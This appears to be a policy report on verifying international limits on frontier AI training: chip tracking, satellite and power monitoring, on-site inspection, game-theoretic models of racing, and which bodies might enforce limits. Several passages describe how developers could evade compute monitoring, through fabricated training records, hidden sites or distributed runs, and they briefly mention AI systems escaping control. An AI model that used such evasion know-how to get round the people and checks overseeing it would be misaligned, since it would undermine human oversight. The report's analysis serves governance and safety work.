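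Nvidia plans to make foreign companies that rent out its chips install a location tool, and to inspect chips in person after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for customers who fail to comply. Those chips are about 0.5% of Epoch's total. A US House committee has passed a bill that would require location tracking for exported chips, and Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that the Senate has included its own version in the annual defence bill. These measures serve American export controls, and China would be unlikely to accept an American company's word about where chips are. They could still show whether the technology works before a treaty depends on it.

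### A large training run from the outside

Suppose a company plans a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which California's law begins to apply. Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a realistic rate is 4 × 10^14.

Chip-hours = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

With 100,000 chips, the run takes 694 hours, or 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt per chip. The company's site therefore needs about 100 MW, roughly the average demand of 80,000 American homes, and uses about 69 gigawatt-hours over the run.

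Such a site is hard to hide because it needs a very large power supply, and nearly all the electricity turns into heat that the cooling system must remove. Even a 10 MW site, whose chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, stands out because it needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. The sample was small, so 10 MW is only an approximate threshold for detection.

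Electricity records can support the satellite images, since AI chips draw power steadily day and night. But so do smelters, chip factories and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. Both methods expose few secrets, and a country can use satellites without the other country's consent. Neither method can show whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

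### Inside the data centre

On-site inspectors can count the chips and compare them with the registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such visits as possible now, though they take a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most thorough audits, which would include destroying sample chips to examine them and watching constantly for deception, are not yet feasible.

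An inspector can't see what a chip is computing, so researchers have proposed repeating parts of the work. The developer records its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model during training. A trusted computer then picks segments at random, repeats the training from one snapshot to the next and compares the results. If a share f of the segments is false and the computer checks n of them:

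Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the segments are false and a false segment always fails the check, 50 checks have a 92% chance of finding at least one. But Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fabricate convincing records, and that researchers still need better tests for this.

Repeating declared work can't reveal work that the developer left out. Power meters and other sensors could help by measuring how hard the chips are working, so that inspectors could account for chip time much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. The declared run accounts for 69 million, and the developer has to explain the other 3 million. If the measurements are accurate to 5%, the uncertainty is 3.6 million chip-hours, enough for a run of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That would be tolerable under a limit of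 10^26 FLOP, but it is about five times the limit of 10^24 in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft ban.

Devices called network taps could record a sample of the data that passes between chips and compare it with what the declared work should produce. The chips could also sign digital certificates of the code and data that produced a model. These certificates would be the most direct evidence, but they depend on security features that have often failed. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features from Intel and its competitor AMD in 2024. Flaws built into a chip usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

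For these reasons, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, expects faster progress with separate devices than with new features on chips. It estimates that engineers might design and install such devices after several months of focused effort, while new chips would take several years to become a meaningful share of the total. The first estimate looks optimistic. In 2026 the hardware company Amodo was still building a pilot system with network taps on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded team tried to defeat the equipment and published its findings, including failures. These descriptions come from the builders themselves, in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, and a test on a few racks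 is weak evidence of how the equipment would perform at a site with 100,000 chips.

### Model tests, internal use and witnesses

Hardware checks can show how a company trained a model but not whether the model is dangerous. Finding that out requires testing the model, and Scholefield and colleagues point out that even rewording a test can change the result considerably. Verification can't improve a poor test, but it could prove that the model a company uses is the one that passed. Amodo gives the example of a model that does AI research inside its developer's laboratory.

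Internal use is much harder to check than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests software that would examine everything people ask a model, the tools it uses and its answers, and flag forbidden research. The software would see nearly everything a laboratory does, and it would work only on chips that inspectors already monitor.

Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could help with all four questions and need no new technology. Weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's own staff noticed things that no satellite could have seen. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes almost ready to use, but their value is uncertain because much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Whistleblowing would also be far riskier for an employee in a country that imprisons dissidents than for one in California. Intelligence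 agencies can gather evidence without the other side's consent, but governments often can't share it without revealing how they got it.

### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to steal a model or plan an attack. Verification methods differ greatly in how much they expose.

| Method | What it can show | Maturity | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
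| Supply-chain records | Who bought the chips | Usable now, with gaps | Customers and sales |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Early use | Location |
| Satellite and power data | Large data centres, not their use | Usable now above about 10 MW | Few |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and running | Usable now | Layout, equipment, nearby military work |
| Features on chips | Which code and data a chip used | Partly available, not secure enough | Weights and data if security fails |
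| Taps and sensors | Whether activity matches declarations | Small pilots | Patterns of work, possibly data |
| Model tests | Some dangerous abilities | In use, unreliable | The model's behaviour and the test questions |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever staff know | Usable now | Whatever staff know |

Harack and colleagues propose a way to reduce the conflict. While a developer trains its model, equipment in its data centre produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but anyone who later receives the data can check that the two match. The developer brings its files to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there check the files against the codes and run the agreed tests. Only the results leave the building, so the other country learns whether the model complied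 without holding a copy of it.

The testers also have secrets to protect. Questions about biological weapons can be dangerous in themselves, and a developer who saw them in advance could train its model to pass. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have already demonstrated a test in which both sides kept their data private. It relied on a type of hardware, already available on some leading AI chips, that keeps data hidden while a chip works on it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not trust it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The neutral data centre would have to be much more secure, and it still needs research.

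Either country might also suspect the other of using the monitoring devices for espionage or sabotage. To reduce this suspicion, Baker and colleagues suggest publishing simple designs for both sides to examine and taking some devices apart at random. Even so, armed forces are unlikely to let foreign equipment into their own data centres. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort. They also suggest an inexpensive step that governments could take now, which is to avoid building AI data centres next to secret military equipment.

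### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Treaty proposals base their thresholds on compute because it can be measured before training begins, while a model's abilities often become clear only afterwards. The thresholds vary widely, even between proposals that share an author. Andrea Miotti helped to draft the treaty with the 10^21 FLOP threshold, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 2025 plan by him and colleagues would require licences from 10^25 and prohibit training only above 10^27. Thresholds this far apart reflect political judgements about risk as much as scientific ones.

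Any fixed compute figure becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for language models. After two years, developers need only a ninth (1/3 × 1/3) of the original compute to reach the same ability. The table applies this to the 10^26 run, assuming the same kind of chip and 29 days of training.

| Years from now | Compute for the same ability (FLOP) | Chips needed | Power |
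|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 33,000 | 33 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 11 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3,700 | 3.7 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.2 MW |

If the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, a model that needed that much compute at the start could be trained legally two years later with about a tenth of it. A run just under the limit would then produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. To keep restricting the same abilities, the parties would have to lower the threshold to about 10^25 after two years and 10^24 after four. By the third year, a site able to train a model with those abilities would be too small for Clymer's classifier to find reliably. Better chips would make this happen sooner.

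Belfield, by contrast, expects thresholds to rise so that they still cover only the few largest models. That makes sense if the aim is to examine each new generation of frontier models, but not if it is to stop anyone from gaining a particular dangerous ability. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could indefinitely prevent a given ability from spreading. They think verification could give people time to understand new models and prepare defences before others can build such models cheaply. Limits on chip production could extend that time, but would heavily burden everyone who uses chips for harmless work.

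A threshold can apply to a data centre's capacity instead of a single training run. The United States is preparing export rules for foreign data centres with more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, which cites TechCrunch. Capacity is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what the chips are computing. But 750 H100s need less than 1 MW, so a treaty with a limit this low would have to rely on sales records and declarations rather than satellites.

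### The hard cases

Training might not stay in a few huge sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. Devices attached to individual chips would still work at small sites, but they would be much harder to find, because a 1 MW data centre can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.

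Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, with far less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit for such further training is 10^23 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 69,000 chip-hours, a thousandth of what the 10^26 FLOP run takes, so nobody could detect it from outside. Inspectors would need access to the developer's records and equipment.

None of these hardware methods covers copied models. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, some of which can run on home computers. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. An agreement would therefore have to apply its checks before a developer publishes a model.

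Existing chips are a more manageable problem. If inspectors track all new production, they need to find the old chips only once, when the agreement begins. Those chips will gradually fail or become outdated, so the most dangerous period would be the first few years, when the parties also have the least experience of working together.

### How much confidence would each agreement need?

An agreement to report incidents needs the least verification. A missed report does limited damage, and victims, employees or outside researchers may reveal it, though they won't always, as the Medicare breach showed. States would lose little by joining even if some members reported badly, so this kind of agreement can start before any new verification technology is ready.

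Parties to an agreement on common tests before release need moderate confidence that the tested model is the one on sale. Private testing of the kind that Anthropic and the British institute demonstrated may be enough for commercial products, but it would not show that a company has declared every model it uses internally.

An agreement to declare or license the largest training runs would require the parties to find nearly all big data centres. Supply records, satellite images and site visits could probably identify them now for runs near 10^26 FLOP, as long as governments admit inspectors. A conditional treaty, which lets training continue until the risk is too high, would need much more verification. Inspectors would have to know what happens inside each site, including after training, and a violation could do irreversible harm before anyone reacts. Harack and colleagues think rules on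 data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The parties would also need to agree in advance how to respond to unclear evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with questions, then moving on to targeted investigations, closer monitoring and, if necessary, a temporary shutdown of the site.

A full halt is easier to check in one respect, because inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off without learning what they compute. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready, so a pause today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. That would also shut down much ordinary AI use. A halt also requires the most confidence that nobody is cheating, since one secret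 project might cause the disaster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 chips could complete a 10^26 run in a month. Present methods could therefore support a halt meant to slow everyone down for a few years, but not one that would fail if a single large site went undetected.

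## What would make states join and comply?

Inspectors can tell a government whether its rival is cheating, but the government also needs a reason to sign an agreement and keep it. Game theorists study this problem by assigning a number to each possible outcome for how much a state values it.

### A model with two states

Suppose two states can each restrain their AI developers or let them race. If both show restraint, each gets 6. A state that races alone gets 10 unless disaster strikes, with probability p, which costs both sides 20. On average, racing alone is worth:

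10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p

If a state expects its rival to show restraint, it does better by showing restraint too when 10 − 30p is less than 6, which means p is above 4/30, or about 13%.

Working out what a state should do if its rival races requires two more payoffs. Suppose that, if there is no disaster, a state that holds back alone gets 0 and each state gets 3 if both race. Assume for now that one racer is as likely to cause a disaster as two. The table shows one state's expected payoff at two levels of risk.

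| Risk of disaster | This state's choice | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Restrain | 6 | −1 |
| 5% | Race | 8.5 | 1.85 |
| 20% | Restrain | 6 | −4 |
| 20% | Race | 4 | −1.6 |

At a 5% risk, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Abraham, Kavner and Moon apply to AI in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. At a 20% risk, each state does better by holding back if its rival does, but still does better by racing if its rival races. Two governments that both take the danger seriously could therefore stay in a race with a payoff of −1.6 each, when mutual restraint would give each of them 6. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* and think it describes the race to superintelligence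 better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

Making the disaster worse would not end such a race, because a state whose rival is racing suffers the disaster whether it races or not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result and contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where a state that waits can avoid the war. But if a second racer would add enough danger, a state should hold back even when its rival races. If one racer creates a 20% risk, for example, this holds when two would raise the risk above about 30%.

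A state that puts the risk at 20% should choose restraint if it is at least 55% sure that its rival will too. The required confidence rises to 84% at a 15% risk and falls to 30% at a 30% risk. A state's estimate of the risk and its trust in verification therefore matter as much as goodwill. Two hostile governments that put the risk at 30% would need little trust to stop racing, but even friendly ones would be tempted to race if they put it at 5%.

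Inspection can also make cheating less attractive. If inspectors catch a secret racer early enough for the other state to restart, the cheat ends up in an ordinary race. Even at a 5% risk, a 38% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gets a similar figure, 32%, from a more detailed model of a pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work at the start, but less than six if it did so after two years. As the pause goes on, the other side has less time to react and needs more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. The dates depend on invented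 values, but the time to react shrinks in any long pause that lets countries keep adding chips.

### How far can the model be trusted?

The numbers in the two-state model are invented too, and the result depends heavily on them. If winning alone were worth 60 instead of 10, the risk would have to exceed 68% before restraint became the better choice. If the harm from the disaster were 200 instead of 20, a 2% risk would be enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that agreements could be stable if states value victory no more than 1.5 times as much as cooperation, but that this ratio could be between 2 and 10 for states that want as many resources as possible. States may also care mostly about being ahead, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes, in which case any pause that the rival does not match is a loss.

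In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a fuller model in which racing carries a 15% risk. If two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, the model's formulas make a mutual pause stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Mutual racing also remains stable until that ratio reaches almost nine. The researchers think governments increasingly fear losing control, but their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in 2025.

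Both models treat a state as one person making one choice. Real governments face elections and lobbying, and they can take small steps and watch how the other side responds. Taking small steps makes cooperation easier to start, unless a single act of cheating could decide the contest. Roussel and colleagues also expect that a pause would be harder to sustain with more competitors.

### Benefits, chips and markets

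Sharing the benefits of AI makes mutual restraint more valuable. If mutual restraint were worth 8 instead of 6, it would be worthwhile at a risk of 7% instead of 13%. Belfield would have an international agency share benefits as well as inspect, and would let only countries that followed its rules import the most advanced chips. But a model useful enough to attract members may be dangerous in their hands. Letting them use it remotely is safer, but the supplier can then cut them off, as happened in June under the American order to Anthropic. The leading country may also refuse to share. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

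The United States already uses chips as leverage. A rule the Commerce Department released on 16 November covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent computing power to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Suppliers need a licence if they know such a company will get more than the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that it also applies when an intermediary trains models for a restricted company.

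Such controls could support an agreement by keeping the follower behind. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But the rule does not offer China more chips in return for safer development. The penalty may slow China's developers, but because it stays in place whatever China does, it gives the government no reason to restrain them.

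Controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they are allowed to buy, because China was building its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. If so, the leverage could last for some time, though he has an interest in saying the policy works. China can also retaliate. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers need, and restricted their export in 2025.

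Pax Silica, a supply-chain group that the United States launched in December 2025, is partly a response to that dependence. It had 24 signatories by July, according to Investing News Network's *Pax Silica* (2026). On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology and infrastructure. The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), proposes five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. The group includes many of the countries that could make chip sales depend on safety, but that is not its purpose. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

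Closing a market to unsafe models, as the EU can, reduces the commercial reward for racing but does little about the military one. It also deprives businesses in that market of a product they may rely on.

### Sanctions and the Security Council

Sanctions, like the certification of regulators, work best against smaller countries. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of its new chip rule. Sanctions on the United States or China would hurt the countries imposing them and invite retaliation. Sanctions are also slow. Iran endured years of them before accepting limits on its nuclear program in 2015, and a government that discovered a secret training run might have only months to act.

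The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but only if nine of its 15 members vote in favour and no permanent member vetoes. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement. The United States and China could therefore each veto enforcement against their own laboratories.

The Security Council is more promising when its permanent members all fear the same outside groups. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state to make AI developers contain dangerous systems and report any that escape. It would bind all 193 UN members at once, without each having to ratify it. But the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 mainly collects reports and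 offers help, and any permanent member could again veto new sanctions.

### The threat of sabotage

A state can threaten sabotage without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country facing a rival's permanent dominance may consider sabotaging its AI projects or attacking its data centres. If each side expects this, neither gains much by racing. In the two-state model, cutting the reward for racing alone from 10 to 5 would make restraint the best reply to restraint, even with no risk of disaster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes attacks that escalate from hacking and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supplies. For the threat to work, each side would need to be able to see the other's projects and damage them.

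Hendrycks and his co-authors note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964, which suggests that such threats are less credible than they sound. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the threat would work only if rivals shared some basic beliefs about the danger, and that a mistake could lead to nuclear war. They also expect this kind of deterrence to be temporary because chips and algorithms will improve, though they accept that an unrestrained race raises the risk of war too. An attack could also end the inspections that an agreement depends on, as the strikes on Iran did at the bombed sites.

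### Two powers, a club or everyone?

Supporters of a US–China agreement point out that two countries can settle terms more easily than 193, and that these two host nearly all the leading developers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a plan in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Gan uses this plan as a test case, and the five-year pause is far longer than his example would support, even with cheap monitoring.

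Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans must be involved in any major military action using AI. China's state news agency quoted Xi more generally on keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither side gave up an advantage by agreeing, since no government wants a machine to start a war without its permission, and the published accounts mention no way to check compliance. On frontier development, by contrast, Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and the planned channel for AI incidents was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Miller notes in *The chip war's next battleground* that the summit also ended without an extension of the two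 countries' trade truce, which expires in January.

Belfield prefers a club that grows. The United States would develop frontier AI with its allies and companies, and seek agreements with adversaries last. Pax Silica's expansion shows that countries will quickly join a club that offers investment and secure supplies, but not that they would accept limits on AI in return. China's foreign ministry has already objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", VOA reports. A club that restrained itself while China raced would get the worst result in the two-state model, so it would probably keep racing until China joined.

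A universal approach, which António Guterres and many Chinese researchers favour, would give every country a voice and leave careless developers fewer places to move. But the United States rejected global controls in September, so a universal treaty would either omit the leading AI power or be weak enough for it to accept. Any limit on frontier training therefore seems to require an understanding between the United States and China first. A club of states could then help enforce the limit, and a wider treaty could bring in everyone else. Other states can begin incident reporting without waiting for the two powers, because a country that reports incidents before others do puts itself at little disadvantage.

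### Do middle powers have leverage?

Some countries without frontier developers control things that those developers need. Japanese companies dominate the market for the light-sensitive chemicals used to print advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix supply the fast memory in AI chips. Together these countries could slow the growth of computing power in both the United States and China, although chips already installed would keep working.

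Using that power would hurt these countries. Their companies would lose some of their best customers, and Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence. Singapore's experience also suggests that Washington has more leverage over its partners than they have over it. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration on 15 November. The next day, the United States put it on a list of five countries that need licences for advanced chips, because it feared the chips would be diverted.

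Middle powers would have more influence if they worked through groups that Washington values. Australia, Finland, Germany, Norway and Singapore have joined Pax Silica, and their leaders also signed the Nordic call for control of frontier AI. These five countries could ask the Pax Silica working group on security to adopt common rules for containing AI systems during tests. To apply real pressure, they would need support from Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and Japan's leader was not among the call's original signatories.

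## Which bodies are best placed for which tasks?

If the United States and China agreed on limits, an organisation would have to apply them. Incident reporting also needs an organisation to run it, even without such an agreement. Six criteria help to compare the candidates.

Technical skill means having staff who can test a frontier model or judge someone else's test. Speed matters because developers release new models every few months. Legitimacy means that countries without frontier developers accept a body's decisions as fair, which usually requires giving them a say. The states that host those developers also have to take part, since only they have authority over the laboratories. Some tasks require power to inspect or enforce. Finally, a body should resist capture, which means starting to serve the companies or governments it should be supervising.

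These criteria conflict. A body that gives 193 states a vote gains legitimacy but loses speed, and strong inspection powers are the most likely to deter the United States and China from joining. The importance of each criterion also depends on the task. A body that collects incident reports doesn't need to punish anyone, but an inspectorate that can't enter a laboratory is of little use, even if its voting rules are fair.

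The ratings below are judgements about each body as it is now, except that the new agency and the US–China body don't exist yet.

| Body | Skill in frontier AI | Speed | Legitimacy | US and China | Power to inspect or enforce | Main capture risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Low | Medium | High | Both | None | Voting blocs |
| UN Security Council | Low | Fast without a veto | Medium | Both, with vetoes | High in theory | Permanent members |
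| New UN-linked agency | Would need building | Slow to create | Potentially high | Uncertain | Whatever members grant | Main funders, large developers |
| IAEA | Low | Slow to change its mandate | Fairly high | Both | Strong, but only for nuclear material | States on its board |
| ITU | Medium | Medium | Fairly high | Both | None | Chinese state bodies, large companies |
| OECD and G7 | Medium | Fairly fast | Low outside rich democracies | US only | None | Rich states |
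| G20 | Low | Fast when leaders agree | Medium | Both | None | The host's priorities |
| Network of AI safety institutes | High | Fast | Limited | US only | None without consent | Developers that grant access |
| WAICO | Unproven | Unproven | Highest among its members | China only | None | China |
| US–China body | Potentially high | Fast if relations hold | Low | Both | Whatever the two agree | The two governments |
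| ISO and IEC | Medium | Slow | Medium | Both | None | Companies that supply the experts |

### The close calls

The IAEA has spent decades inspecting governments that might have something to hide, and no other candidate has comparable experience. But its inspectors know reactors and enrichment plants, and its statute covers only atomic energy. Two-thirds of its members must ratify any change to the statute. Members approved an amendment to enlarge its board in 1999, but more than 25 years later too few had ratified it. A new agency looks like the better choice for inspecting AI, though it would still need the consent of the same governments. It could copy the IAEA's methods and hire some of its staff without inheriting its dispute with Iran.

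The General Assembly could set up such an agency, but only the Security Council could order states to obey it. The Council acts quickly when no permanent member objects. It ordered every state to cut off money for terrorism 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. There is little sign of similar agreement on AI. On 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that called for a more effective UN. Diario Libre's *Declaración de Shenzhen* (2026) lists its four subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risks. Putin said the text set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

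The G20 is well suited to launching an international AI body, but not to running one. Its technical staff is weaker than the OECD's, but its members include China and India. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and it proposed global principles for AI at the General Assembly in September, Regroup Playbook reports. Britain could also take up an older idea, described in *International AI Institutions*, for a G20 committee to coordinate AI governance. The April 2009 summit, which Britain hosted during the financial crisis, is an encouraging precedent. Leaders there created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates bank regulators without a treaty. However, the G20 works by consensus, its chair and priorities change every year, and a host may try to exclude a member, as Trump did in 2025 when he said he would not invite South Africa to the next summit.

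The ITU and the ISO–IEC committee compete more directly. Stokel-Walker reports that in July Bilel Jamoussi of the ITU called standards the most practical way to start cooperating on AI. That month the ITU launched a group on verifying the identity of AI agents, with support from Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments. If such a system worked, the victim of a break-in might learn within minutes whose agent was responsible. Identity verification suits the ITU because it already deals with communications networks, while ISO and IEC have more experience with rules for managing companies and testing products. None of the three has much experience testing whether a model could escape control, so the safety institutes should write those tests.

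The testing network and WAICO are less like rivals than they seem, because the network has expertise in testing models while WAICO offers training to countries with few testers. The network's biggest weakness is China's absence. In 2025, Chinese institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The network could invite the association to compare methods without showing it unreleased American models.

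A US–China body would include the two essential states and could be very small. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two directly linked offices that exchanged notices of missile launches and arms inspections for decades. Similar offices for AI could start with a few staff. But each government would decide what to tell the other, and everyone else would have to trust the two states with the most to gain from frontier AI.

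### One organisation or many?

AI governance is now a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to examine whether one central organisation would be better.

A central organisation can be powerful. Their main example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules carried so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them. But in December 2019, just before their paper appeared, the WTO's appeals body lost the ability to hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. If one member can disable a central body, it helps to have other bodies that can keep working.

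Centralisation also saves effort, which matters most to poor countries. A government with three AI experts can't send them to a dozen forums. But large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. The later talks also covered more difficult subjects, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay.

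Wide membership can weaken the rules too. Negotiators kept most of the 2015 Paris climate agreement non-binding so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States has since left twice. If there are several institutions, a reluctant state can accept some rules without accepting them all. It can also take an issue to whichever forum suits it. Rich countries moved the rules on patents and copyright from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, despite poorer countries' protests. But supporters of a landmine ban also changed forums when talks stalled, and this led to a treaty.

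Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than whether to centralise, and that getting stuck with a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate their work and fill gaps without being told to. By late 2026, AI bodies rarely contradicted each other, partly because little of what they wrote was binding. They coordinated somewhat, as when the Paris Call built on the testing network. But none had gained the right to enter a laboratory, and another forum would probably not change that, because two governments would have to consent.

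In 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts from 33 countries, decided against recommending an international AI agency "currently" in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The experts cited the difficulty of building large institutions and said they didn't know whether AI's future would be good or bad. They preferred to connect existing bodies through a small office in the UN Secretariat. They accepted that this could change if the risks became more acute, because AI might then need monitoring, verification, enforcement and emergency responses.

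The advisers gave no test for deciding when the risks had become acute enough. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents are good reasons to reopen the question. But the practical difficulties have also grown, because the United States has rejected global controls and cut its funding for the UN.

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, proposes centralising very little and dividing the rules into three layers. Binding rules would cover loss of control over AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Voluntary cooperation would cover technical matters such as testing methods and the format of incident reports. Content, data and industrial policy would stay national. Stauffacher's model is banking regulation after the 2008 crisis, when governments agreed on stricter shared rules only for banks whose collapse could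 endanger the whole financial system.

The binding core would apply to models that pass a compute threshold and show abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Stauffacher puts the threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. The UN scientific panel would review the threshold, and states would negotiate the core in the Global Dialogue. The safety institutes, the OECD and the ITU would handle technical cooperation.

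A narrow core should be easier to negotiate than a general AI treaty, and it would treat American and Chinese models alike. However, the proposal doesn't say who would inspect laboratories or respond to a violation. Its banking precedent is also only partly reassuring. Credit Suisse was on the list of systemically important banks when it ran into crisis in March 2023, and the Swiss government arranged a hurried sale instead of following the plan regulators had prepared. The financial system survived, but an AI system that had escaped control might not leave governments time to improvise.

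### Too strong or too weak?

An agency able to stop any training run would have power over one of the world's most valuable technologies. Whoever controlled it could approve their friends' projects and block their rivals'. The agency would also give lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But they add that powerful states and companies may also capture a system of many separate bodies, because they can afford to send people to every meeting. Some simple safeguards would be for members to bar the agency from building its own models, make it publish its reasons and let its mandate expire unless they renew it.

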